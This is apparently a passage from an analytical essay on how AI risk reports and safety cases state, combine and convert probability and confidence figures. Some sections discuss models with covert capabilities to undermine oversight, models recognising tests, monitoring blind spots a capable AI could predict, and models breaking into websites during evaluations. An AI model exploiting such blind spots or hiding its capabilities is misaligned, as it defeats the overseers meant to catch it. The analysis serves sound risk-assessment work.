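Here $P_k$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $k$ occurs, $H_k$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_k$ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Separate terms cover deliberately engineered misalignment and harm by routes other than the eight Anthropic examined.

Nobody could calculate the sum from the report, because Anthropic describes the factors in words:

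| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Chance that safeguards prevent catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known: the company has reason to think it exists | Expected harm low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive: it would appear in many situations | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent: it would appear only in situations that tests might miss | Expected harm from severe forms low | Likely |

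Mowshowitz accepts the equation as an accounting identity but doubts that it helps, because nobody knows how to measure the terms. That may be too dismissive, since the equation shows that the parts are expected values, which Anthropic could add whatever the correlation between them. It also shows that any error caused by correlation would be in the products.

Anthropic's most important claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If that claim is false, the company has less reason to believe that dangerous misalignment is absent, and less reason to believe that safeguards would stop it. $P_k$ and $U_k$ would then both be higher than they seem.

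Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities. If they do, the probability of severe hidden misalignment is 10%, and safeguards would fail to prevent 80% of the harm. If they don't, the figures are 1% and 5%. On average, $P$ is 1.9% and $U$ is 12.5%, and their product is 0.24%. The correct average of the product is

$$0.9 \times 1\% \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 10\% \times 80\% = 0.845\%,$$

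more than three times as high. The equation itself is still exact if $U$ means the share of *expected* harm that remains. The mistake would come from judging the two factors separately and then multiplying the answers, which is easy to do when each has its own section of the argument.

Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz agrees for now that they don't, but he distrusts the evidence, much of which comes from tests that the models may recognise. He also notes that Anthropic didn't notice its models breaking into real websites during evaluations until it reviewed old records after a similar incident at OpenAI. If the company can miss that, the absence of detected sabotage is weaker evidence that none took place.

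In its argument about safeguards, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. If a monitor had an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, its chance of catching at least one of twenty would be $1-0.8^{20}$, or almost 99%. But if there were a 10% chance that all the attempts fell into a blind spot, that figure would drop to 89%, and further attempts could not raise it above 90%.

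Such blind spots are plausible. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's monitoring leaves out some uses, and that a sufficiently aware AI system could in principle predict which ones. A second filtering stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also discards most of the genuine cases in two of the company's tests. He considers this acceptable if the discarded cases are roughly random, but a real problem if they follow a pattern.

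### Why the grade rose to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), linked the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic repeated the rating in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, explaining that it reflected greater uncertainty after those incidents came to light. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution.

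This reveals something about what the grade measures. Suppose the company's median estimate stayed at 0.01% while its range of uncertainty widened. For a lognormal distribution, an increase in the error factor from 3 to 10 would have these effects:

| Error factor | Median | Mean | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.013% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.027% | 0.1% |

More uncertainty by itself leaves the median unchanged, so a grade that rises because of it isn't simply a best guess. The grade could be a mean, as Anthropic's definition implies, or it could work like an upper bound, as the appeal to caution suggests. Here the mean doubles and the upper bound more than triples, so the change of grade is compatible with either.

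Mowshowitz has a simpler objection to "very low". The total must be at least low because it includes the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which Anthropic rates as low. The pilot report has the same problem, and the same explanation may apply here. Mowshowitz thinks nobody has a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and he would lean towards "medium" himself.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by the blogger Mowshowitz, lists four threat models with separate grades, of which misalignment is one. The grade for automated research and development, which concerns AI systems speeding up AI progress, stayed at "low", though with less confidence because the models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests. The grade for known types of chemical and biological weapon also rose, after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers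 that it had previously overlooked. According to Mowshowitz, the company retroactively changed its February grade from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic had published that February assessment in its first Risk Report under the current version of its safety policy. The report covered what Anthropic called a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks, so even a numerical total would have included only those risks. In August the core threat models did not include cyberattacks, an omission that Mowshowitz finds odd. Yet incidents in cybersecurity tests changed the misalignment grade. The same incidents would surely have affected an assessment of cyberattack risk too, which makes the uncertainties about the two threats correlated.

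### What outside reviewers endorse

The evaluation organisation METR and an internal team at Anthropic reviewed the pilot report. Bowman and colleagues write that both agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Both had access to evidence beyond the report.

METR has since adopted a scale, used in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that rates the information and the reasoning behind each claim as sufficient or as having significant or critical issues. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion. A critical issue is serious enough that METR disagrees significantly with that conclusion. METR separately judges whether the evidence strongly supports the claim.

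These ratings concern the quality of an argument, so they can't serve as confidence levels, and "sufficient" doesn't correspond to any percentage. The middle rating can also hide uncertainty. If a reviewer finds several significant issues but none of them overturns the conclusion, someone who reads only the conclusion still sees "low". A numerical expected risk would have to rise a little with every issue that made a worse outcome more likely.

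Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its argument but can't check the underlying records, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than that of the pilot's reviewers. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. Its comments led METR to change some details but none of the conclusions.

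### What the EU code of practice requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for a judgement about the total more directly than any of the other documents. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, a company estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words.

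The company must also set acceptance criteria. For the four named risks, these are tiers based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company then decides whether each risk is acceptable and whether the *overall* systemic risk is.

Capability tiers are a poor basis for the overall decision. A model might be one tier below the limit in both biology and hacking, but those two ratings can't be added. The code leaves each company to explain how it gets from the separate tiers to an overall assessment.

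Signatories to the code have to include a safety margin that suits the risk. The margin should allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, improvements after the assessment, safeguards that stop working, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. Anthropic's revised February grade is an example of evidence about past accuracy. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin or how confident a company should be that it is large enough.

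If the company does have numbers, a margin is easy to carry over to the total, but the confidence behind it is not. Let $\hat{R}_i$ be the estimate for threat model $i$, and suppose that no true risk is more than $m$ times its estimate. Then

$$T = \sum_i R_i \le m \sum_i \hat{R}_i,$$

so the total is also within a factor of $m$. With four estimates of 0.1% and a margin of two, it is at most 0.8%. If the company is 95% confident in each margin, the union bound guarantees only 80% confidence that all four hold. If the only thing that could break them is one shared error, so that they all hold or all fail, the confidence is still 95%. Nobody can tell which of these applies from four margins chosen separately.

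### What a reader can infer from a grade

Some institutions give such words numerical meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "very unlikely" to mean a probability of at most 10%. Read that way, Anthropic's claims would be alarming. If severe, pervasive misalignment had a 10% chance of existing and safeguards had a 60% chance of stopping the catastrophe that would otherwise follow, the risk of catastrophe would be 4%. Anthropic presumably means something far smaller, but readers have to guess how much smaller.

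A grade such as "low" can also combine probability and severity in an unknown way. Clymer and colleagues cite a matrix from the International Civil Aviation Organization that rates the two separately, with five levels for each. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.001% chance of a million deaths both come to ten expected deaths, but a regulator who put preventing the worst disasters above almost everything else would not treat them as the same risk.

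Comparisons are more informative, as long as the scope stays the same, because "higher than for previous models" shows the direction of change even if the levels are vague. But Anthropic's threat model for Opus 4.6 included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the August definition, as Mowshowitz notes, excludes honest mistakes. A model that became more careless might have received a worse grade under the earlier definition and the same grade under the later one. The change from "very low" to "low" is easier to interpret, because Anthropic gave a reason for it and the narrower scope can't explain an increase.

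If all the grades measure the same kind of harm on the same scale, a reader can also infer that the total is at least as high as the highest separate grade. The total can also be higher than that grade. Suppose "low" meant an expected annual risk between 0.01% and 0.1%, and a developer gave that grade to all four of its threat models. The expected total would be between 0.04% and 0.4%, and most of that range is above the band for "low".

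A regulator could remove much of this doubt by asking each company what range of probabilities each word covers, what event and period it refers to, and whether the company placed its mean or an upper bound in that range. A company may reasonably worry that answering would commit it to estimates it feels unable to defend, but if it can distinguish "low" from "very low", it must already have some idea of where the boundary lies.

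Anthropic's published grades give neither an expected value nor a confidence bound. The August report defines an expected value but describes it in words. The numerical proposals give at least one of these, as do SaferAI's cyber models, which estimate expected damage in dollars.

| Document | Top-level claim | Number or word | Confidence attached | Risks summed across threat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
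| Clymer and colleagues | Probability of catastrophe during deployment is below a threshold such as 0.1% | Number | No set level | One limit for all; adding up probabilities is optional |
| Buhl and colleagues | Yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million | Number | Developer explains its confidence; no set level | One limit for all, but the argument checks capabilities separately |
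| Goemans and colleagues | The system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk | Neither; true or false | None in the claim | No; covers cyber risk only |
| Greenblatt's proposal | Existential risk over a company's lifetime is below 0.25% | Number | None; the figure is itself a degree of belief | Yes, and across systems and companies |
| Bowman and colleagues | Sabotage risk is very low but not completely negligible | Word | "Moderately confident" in two premises | One overall grade, no numerical sum |
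| Anthropic, on Opus 4.6 | Overall risk is "Very low but not negligible" | Word | None attached to the grade | One overall grade for this threat |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Misalignment risk is low (previously very low) | Word, for a quantity defined as an expected value | No percentage; more uncertainty than before | A sum in symbols within misalignment; other threat models graded separately |
| EU code of practice | Each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable | Either | Safety margin, with no set size or confidence level | Overall judgement required, method left to the company |

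## How can confidence in a safety claim be turned into an expected risk?

A developer who is 95% confident that a risk is at most 0.1% has said nothing about how large it might be in the other 5% of cases. Anyone who wants to include the claim in an expected total has to fill that gap. Let $b$ be the bound and $a$ the doubt, and suppose that the risk is at most $m$ even if it exceeds $b$. Then

$$E[R] \le (1-a)\,b + a\,m,$$

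because the risk averages at most $b$ over the cases where the claim is true and at most $m$ over the rest. The limit still holds if the true doubt is smaller than $a$, since $m$ is larger than $b$.

A developer who knows nothing about the bad case has to set $m$ to 1, which treats catastrophe as certain in that case. The limit is then 95% × 0.1% + 5% × 100%, or about 5.1%. If she can show that the risk would be at most 2% even in the bad case, the limit falls to 0.195%.

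### Why the doubt usually matters more than the bound

The developer could improve her claim by lowering the bound or by becoming more confident in it:

| Claim | Limit on expected risk if $m$ is 100% | Limit if $m$ is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confident that the risk is at most 0.1% | 5.10% | 0.195% |
| 95% confident that it is at most 0.01% | 5.01% | 0.110% |
| 99% confident that it is at most 0.1% | 1.10% | 0.119% |
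| 99% confident that it is at most 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.030% |

When the bad case could be a certain catastrophe, making the bound ten times lower barely changes the limit on expected risk, while cutting the doubt to a fifth cuts that limit to about a fifth. At 95% confidence, the doubt contributes more to the limit than the bound does whenever the bad-case risk $m$ is more than 19 times the bound $b$. In the four-threat example, a failed crux multiplies a risk by 20, so even there the doubt contributes slightly more than half of the limit.

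Very low risk limits leave little room for doubt. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows a risk of one in ten million a year. A developer who is 95% confident that there is no risk can show that her expected risk is within that limit only if the risk in the bad case is at most two in a million a year. If that risk is 2% a year, the probability she gives the bad case can be at most five in a million.

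Developers also choose which claim to defend. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, contrast a strong claim, such as that a system poses no cyber risk, with a weaker one that gives a percentage chance of serious harm and may deserve more confidence. They express the overall belief that the system is safe as a function of the claim and the confidence in it, but don't specify the function. The conversion above similarly combines a claim and the confidence in it to give an expected risk.

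Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a risk is zero, 99% confident that it is at most 0.1%, and certain that it is at most 2%. Combined with the 2% maximum, the first claim alone limits her expected risk to 0.2%, and the second alone limits it to 0.119%. Together, the claims give a 90% chance of no risk, a 9% chance of a risk of at most 0.1%, and a 1% chance of a risk of at most 2%, which limits her expected risk to 0.029%. A safety case with bounds at several confidence levels is therefore much more informative than one with a single bound.

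The figure for the bad case can also be an average instead of a ceiling, and the average is often much lower. If the claim is a 95% bound, this average is the expected shortfall. For one risk in the four-threat example, the expected shortfall is 1.62%, and 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1.62% gives 0.176%, which is exactly the expected risk.

Converting confidence into an expected risk requires the Bayesian reading of confidence. Someone who has the whole distribution should calculate its mean rather than convert a bound. After 3,000 clean tests, a Bayesian who started by treating all failure rates as equally likely has a 95% bound of 0.1% and a mean of 0.033%. Converting the bound with $m$ set to 1 would give a limit about 150 times the mean.

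### Adding the converted figures

Each converted figure is an upper limit on an expected value, so their sum is an upper limit on the expected total, however the risks are correlated. Four claims, each giving 95% confidence that a risk is at most 0.1%, give a limit of 0.78% if the risk in each bad case, $m$, is 2%, and 20.4% if $m$ is 100%. The 0.78% limit is slightly above the true expected total of 0.704% because the cruxes have a 4% chance of failing, while 95% confidence allows for 5%.

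An expected total can also be turned into a confidence bound. Total risk can't be negative, so if it has a probability $P(T \ge t)$ of reaching some level $t$, those cases alone contribute at least $t$ times that probability to the mean. Dividing by $t$ gives Markov's inequality:

$$P(T \ge t) \le \frac{E[T]}{t}.$$

For a 95% bound, the right-hand side must be 5%, so $t$ is the expected total divided by 0.05. An expected total of 0.704% therefore implies a 95% bound of at most 14.1%, whatever the dependence between the summed estimates.

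Markov's inequality gives a bound of 14.1%, far above the actual bounds of 2.3% in version A and 0.4% in version B, and also above the 6.1% that the worst possible dependence would produce. The bound is this high because the inequality allows total risk to be zero 95% of the time and 14.1% the rest of the time. But the four risks can't add up to less than 0.4%. Applying the inequality only to the part above 0.4%, whose mean is 0.304%, gives a bound of 0.4% + 0.304%/0.05, or 6.48%, which is close to the worst case.

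Converting a confidence claim to an expected risk and back doesn't recover the original bound. The claim with a bound of 0.1% and a bad case of 2% gives an expected risk of at most 0.195%. Converting that back gives a 95% bound of 3.9%, which is higher than the bad case. A developer should therefore report the original claim alongside the converted one.

### Where the reasoning comes from

Engineers who assess computer-based systems have long attached confidence levels to claims. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) describe a dependability case as reasoning, based on assumptions and evidence, that supports a claim at a particular level of confidence. They argue that assessing risk properly requires a number for that confidence. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues observe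 that hardly any claim about safety or reliability is certain. Much of the uncertainty is epistemic, so they expect expert judgement will always have a role.

Informally quoting a weaker bound may not allow enough for doubt. Suppose an engineer is 99% confident that a component fails less than once in 100,000 uses, and to be cautious she tells her colleagues to assume one failure in 1,000. With $m$ set to 1, the limit on the expected failure rate is about one in 100. Her figure is safe only if the component would work at least 90% of the time even when her claim is wrong.

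In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues apply the earlier formula for invalid tests to arguments that may be flawed. They add the risk if the argument is sound to the risk if it is flawed, weighting each by the probability of that case. A flaw might lie in the underlying theory, in the way an expert modelled the problem, or in the calculation. Their test case is the estimated risk that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the calculated probability of a disaster is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in ten million to the risk, a hundred times the calculated figure.

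A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the chance that an argument is flawed can be higher than the chance that its conclusion is false. Suppose an argument that a risk is at most 0.1% has a 10% chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The bound then has a 5% chance of being false, in which case the risk is 2%. If the risk is 0.1% whenever the bound holds, the expected risk is 0.195%. An analyst who starts from the 10% chance of a flaw has to use the average risk given a flaw, 1.05%, which gives the same result. Combining the 10% with the 2% would give 0.29%, which is too high because it assumes that every flaw makes the conclusion false.

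### Confidence that several claims all hold

A safety case usually needs many claims to be true at once. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a method of the same name for arguing that engineered systems are trustworthy. The method arranges the claims in a tree, with evidence at the bottom and the main claim at the top. At each step, subclaims support a parent claim, often together with a side-claim stating the conditions under which the step is valid. Reviewers first look for defeaters, which are reasons a step might fail. The remaining doubt is quantified only after the logic has survived this search.

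Assurance 2.0 originally offered two ways to do that. If a parent claim needs $n$ subclaims with doubts $a_1$ to $a_n$, the sum-of-doubts method gives

$$\text{confidence} \ge 1 - (a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n),$$

with a minimum of zero. The product method multiplies the confidences instead:

$$\text{confidence} = (1-a_1)(1-a_2)\cdots(1-a_n).$$

Barrett and colleagues applied both to part of the cyber safety case template, whose main claim is a yes-or-no statement about unacceptable risk. Nobody can test a system for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the template relies on a quick response. The developer claims that it would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. To do this, its monitoring must detect the attack within one day, it must revise the safety case within the next five days, and it must shut the system down within one more day. Each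 of these three subclaims depends on evidence and a side-claim, and the step that joins them has its own side-claim, which makes seven components.

With illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the evidence, and similar doubts about the side-claims, the product method gives about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. The sum-of-doubts method gives zero because the doubts add up to more than 100%. Reaching 95% confidence in the claim would require 99.29% confidence in each of the seven components by the sum of doubts, which allows each a doubt of 5% divided by seven, or 99.27% by the product. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and the complete safety case has many more components.

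They also write that both methods assume the claims are independent. The product method does, as they use it, but the sum of doubts is the union bound, which holds under any dependence. Their derivation contains the correct inequality, but they add that the two sides are equal if the failures are independent. The two sides are equal only if no two claims ever fail together. For example, two independent doubts of 5% give a 9.75% chance of at least one failure, which is less than their sum of 10%.

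Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) confirm this in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, where they describe the sum of doubts as their most conservative formula, with "no dependency assumptions". The 99.29% requirement is therefore more robust than Barrett and colleagues suggest, because it guarantees 95% confidence overall even if the same team, budget or research findings affect several components.

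The two methods agree so closely because claims held with high confidence can hardly be negatively correlated. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, use a formula for the probability that two claims $A$ and $B$ both hold:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)P(B) + \rho\sqrt{P(A)(1-P(A))\,P(B)(1-P(B))}.$$

If two claims are each held at 95% confidence, the chance that both are true is 90.25% if they are independent and 95% if their correlation $\rho$ is 1. That chance can't fall below 90%, which is 100% minus the two 5% doubts, so $\rho$ can't be lower than about −0.05. Independence is therefore close to the worst case.

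### What sharing the doubt changes

Now suppose we are 95% confident in each of four claims that a risk is at most 0.1%. Each risk is 0.1% if its claim is true and 2% if it is false.

| How the doubts are related | Chance that all four claims hold | Average number of false claims when any is false | Average total risk in those cases | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No two claims fail together | 80% | 1 | 2.3% | 0.78% |
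| Independent | 81.5% | 1.08 | 2.4% | 0.78% |
| Entirely shared | 95% | 4 | 8.0% | 0.78% |

The expected number of false claims is 4 × 5%, or 0.2, in every row. If no two claims fail together, exactly one claim is false in 20% of cases, whereas if the doubt is entirely shared, all four are false in 5% of cases. Sharing the doubt therefore leaves more cases with no false claims but makes the remaining cases worse.

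Asking only for confidence that *all* the claims hold therefore creates the same bad incentive as asking only for a 95% bound. Seven components with 95% confidence each would give about 70% confidence overall if their doubts were independent, and 95% if they all shared a single doubt.

The order of the calculation also matters. Suppose the developer first combines the four claims and reports 80% confidence that total risk is at most 0.4%. A reader who knows only this, and that the total could be as high as 8%, has to calculate 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 8%, or 1.92%. Converting each claim to an expected risk first and then adding gives 0.78%. The reader can't tell from the combined claim that a failure in one threat model may leave the other three intact, and so has to assume that all four fail together whenever one does. The two methods agree only if the four claims share the same doubt.

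### Other ways to combine confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either the sum of doubts or the product for general use. Both methods give lower confidence as an argument grows, even if the extra steps make it more convincing. The first step in their new method is to identify how the subclaims support the parent claim.

In Barrett and colleagues' example, the steps are sequential, and the confidence in each is conditional on the earlier ones succeeding. Multiplying such confidences is correct whether or not the steps are independent. The product, which Bloomfield and Rushby calculate as 21.8%, is therefore exact, provided that the confidences really are conditional.

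For separate hazards, they propose a weighted average. In their example, 60% of the concern is about one hazard, 30% about another and 10% about everything else, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The average, 90.5%, is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the system will cope with whichever hazard occurs. The chance that it could cope with all of them is lower. It is 68.4% if the three doubts are independent and could be as low as 65%. A reader who sees "90.5% confidence" in a safety case that covers several threat models needs to know which of these two chances is meant.

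Two different arguments can also support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the claim that a piece of software contains no unreachable code, with 95% confidence from testing and 90% from automatic analysis. If the doubts are independent, both arguments fail only 5% × 10% = 0.5% of the time, so confidence rises to 99.5%. Here, shared doubts reduce confidence. If the argument from testing fails only when the one from analysis also fails, confidence stays at 95%, the same as from testing alone.

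An AI developer's two arguments might be that a system can't help with a biological weapon and that its filters would block the help anyway. With 95% confidence in each argument and the same bound and bad case as before, the expected risk is at most 0.105% if the doubts about the two arguments are independent. If the same mistake could undermine both, the expected risk could be as high as 0.195%. As with the two safeguards discussed earlier, correlation inside a single estimate changes its expected value.

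### Where the numbers come from

Both $a$ and $m$ in these conversions are guesses. Barrett and colleagues point out that a weather forecaster who is right 19 times out of 20 has a record to justify 95% confidence. No developer has a comparable record of safety cases for frontier AI. Barrett and colleagues propose making the guesses more reproducible by having language models play the experts in a Delphi study. Reproducible answers can still be wrong, and in SaferAI's ransomware scenario a language model predicted much smaller increases in risk than human experts did.

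The figure for the bad case is even harder to estimate, since it applies if the developer has misunderstood her own system. She may be able to put an upper bound on it with evidence that doesn't depend on the claim, such as the number of people who would attempt an attack or the strength of safeguards that other teams have tested. If she has no such evidence, a regulator could require her to set $m$ to 1. That would overstate most risks, but it would give her a reason to find out more.

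Numbers can also hide doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers worried about seals in cold weather while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Verbal estimates are no safer. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure.

The best reply to the objection comes from rewriting the limit as

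$$b + a(m-b).$$

Reporting $b$ as the expected risk leaves out the second term, which amounts to setting it to zero. That is also a guess, and it is right only if the claim is certain or the bad case is no worse than the bound. Suppose the developer can say only that her doubt is between 2% and 10%, and that the risk in the bad case is between 0.5% and 20%. With a bound of 0.1%, the limit on her expected risk is then between 0.108% and 2.09%. A regulator might well refuse to base a decision on such a wide range, but every figure in it is higher than 0.1%.

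## Which decisions depend on more than the expected total?

Someone who wants to minimise expected harm and makes only one decision needs to know only the expected total. A safeguard that halves one of the developer's four risks lowers that total by 0.088 percentage points in both version A and version B, so correlation can't change which safeguard is better value for money.

The 4% chance of an 8% annual risk does not make Version B worse, because people suffer from catastrophes rather than from high probabilities, and both versions have the same expected number of catastrophes. Likewise, a coin drawn from a bag of two-headed and two-tailed coins is as good a bet as a fair coin on a single toss, but a much better bet for someone who can watch the first toss before betting on the second.

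This case for ignoring correlation assumes that the developer is free to decide by the expected total alone, can't learn more before deciding, and counts two catastrophes as twice as bad as one. Any of these assumptions may be false.

### When the rule is a confidence bound

A developer has to satisfy whatever rule the regulator writes. Suppose the regulator sets a 1% limit on total risk:

| Figure compared with the 1% limit | Version A, separate cruxes | Version B, shared crux |
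|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 0.704%, passes | 0.704%, passes |
| 95% bound | 2.3%, fails | 0.4%, passes |
| 99% bound | 2.3%, fails | 8.0%, fails |

At 95% confidence, only the developer who based all four estimates on one assumption may deploy. That result is hard to defend, and requiring 95% confidence can also block a developer who has reduced her expected risk. Suppose the developer in version B replaces her single testing method with four separate ones, each half as likely to be invalid as the original. Her expected total falls by more than a fifth, to 0.552%. But the chance that at least one method is invalid is now 7.8%, so her 95% bound rises from 0.4% to 2.3% and she loses permission to deploy.

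A regulator might prefer a bound because it distrusts developers' estimates and wants a margin for error. But a 95% bound gives no protection against an error that has a 4% chance. A 99% bound would still miss rarer errors. For example, it would not cover the failure of a shared crux with a 0.8% chance of failing, although it would cover the failure of one of four separate cruxes that each had that chance.

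Sharing doesn't make a limit on expected shortfall easier to meet. A 3% limit would allow version A, at 2.7%, and forbid version B, at 6.5%. When the developer adopts the four better methods, her expected shortfall falls to 2.4%.

Yet this rule can result in choosing the option with more expected harm. If the shared crux in version B had only a 2% chance of failing, the expected total would be 0.552%, lower than in version A, but the expected shortfall would be 3.4%, above the limit. Expected shortfall is still a better basis for a rule than a confidence bound, but a regulator who cares only about expected harm should limit the expected total instead. Both limits require the developer to estimate how high the risk would be if the crux failed.

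### What a test of the crux is worth

Now suppose the developer can investigate her cruxes before she decides, and the benefits of deployment justify a total risk of up to 2%. Without further evidence, she deploys in both versions because 0.704% is below 2%.

In version B, a perfect test of the shared crux changes her decision only if the crux fails. She then avoids a risk of 8% and gives up benefits worth 2%, a gain of 6 percentage points. This happens 4% of the time, so the test is worth 4% × 6, or 0.24 percentage points of risk. She should run the test if she considers its drawbacks less bad than adding 0.24 points to the total risk.

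In version A, she could test all four cruxes and cancel the deployment if any failed. The gain depends on how many fail:

| Cruxes that fail | Probability | Total risk avoided | Gain after giving up the benefits | Contribution to the test's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.16% | 2.3% | 0.3 points | 0.0425 |
| 2 | 0.88% | 4.2% | 2.2 points | 0.0195 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 6.1% | 4.1 points | 0.0010 |
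| 4 | 0.0003% | 8.0% | 6.0 points | less than 0.0001 |

The contributions add up to 0.063 points, about a quarter of the value of the single test in version B. The four tests would stop the deployment more often, but they would usually prevent a risk only slightly above the acceptable level.

If she can test only one of the four separate cruxes, the other three risks keep their means of 0.176% each, or 0.528% together. If the test fails, the tested risk rises to 2% and the expected total to 2.528%. This happens in 4% of cases, and cancelling then gains 0.528 points, so the test is worth 0.021 points on average.

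These values depend on how much risk the deployment is worth:

| Risk worth accepting | Testing the shared crux | Testing all four separate cruxes | Testing one separate crux |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.096 | 0.085 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.24 | 0.063 | 0.021 |
| 3% | 0.20 | 0.011 | 0 |

In the first row, the developer would deploy only if testing gave good results. She needs every crux to hold in either version, so sharing the crux makes little difference. In the last row, she would deploy even if one of the four cruxes failed, so testing only one is pointless.

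Real tests make mistakes. Suppose deployment is worth a 2% risk, and a test detects 80% of failed cruxes and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. A flagged crux then has a 40% chance of having failed. In version B, a flag raises the expected total to 3.44%, so she cancels, and the test is worth 0.115 percentage points. In version A, a flag on one crux raises the expected total to only 1.39%, so she would deploy anyway and the test is worth nothing.

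The developer may also learn something after deployment. Suppose the cyberattack happens in the first year, and whether each crux holds doesn't change over time. The chance that the cyber crux has failed is then about 45%. In version B, that raises the expected total for the next year to 3.9%, well above 2%, so she should stop. In version A, the expected total is only 1.5%, so under her original rule she should continue. The initial expected total and the disaster are the same in both versions, but the right decision depends on whether the estimates share a crux.

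### Is the average risk a guide to strategy?

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest held by the philanthropic Future Fund, argues that the average risk is of little use for planning. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probability of six steps from a 2021 model by Joseph Carlsmith, all of which would have to happen for an out-of-control AI system to cause a catastrophe. For example, respondents on average gave a 72.8% chance that safe systems would turn out to be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Multiplying the six averages gives an 18.7% risk. When asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave 23.2% on average.

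Bates then built artificial forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. Of 5,000 such forecasts, slightly more than half were below 3%, and about one in 20 were at least 50%. A single low answer makes the product low, however high the other five are.

Bates concludes from this that planning for a middling risk is a poor approach. If the risk is high, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AI to avoid disaster. If it is low, they might treat it like natural pandemics, with little prevention and a huge response when one breaks out. Funders should therefore prepare for both cases and spend much more on finding out which is true. In Bates's analysis, the most useful question is whether people could contain an AI system that tried to take over.

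This argument about the value of learning holds if someone can learn the answer in time. One critic of the essay noted that the same 10% risk can be described as an even chance of 1% or 19%, or as a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. These descriptions call for different strategies only if someone can find out which case is real, or change it. The spread in Bates's results comes from disagreement among respondents, and that disagreement doesn't prove that any feasible research would settle the matter.

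The method also assumes that the answers to the six questions are independent, and Bates acknowledges that it is very sensitive to this. Bates checked the correlations and found more than chance would produce, mostly involving the step about how hard safe systems are to build. Another check kept each respondent's six answers together instead of mixing them:

| Summary of the forecasts | Answers mixed across respondents | Each respondent's answers kept together |
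|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Bates considers the difference tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude, but it is large for an expected risk, because mixing the answers lowers the mean by almost half. The pair of safeguards discussed earlier looked too safe for the same reason. Some of the drop in the mean may come from questions that respondents skipped.

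A critic's example shows how large the effect can be. One forecaster gives 10% for every step and another gives 99%, so their overall estimates are one in a million and 94% respectively. Someone who trusts them equally should expect a risk of about 47%. Choosing between their answers independently at each step gives a mean of only 2.6%. This method would make sense if each forecaster were right about a random half of the steps, but someone who is wrong about one step for a general reason, such as excessive optimism, is probably wrong about others too.

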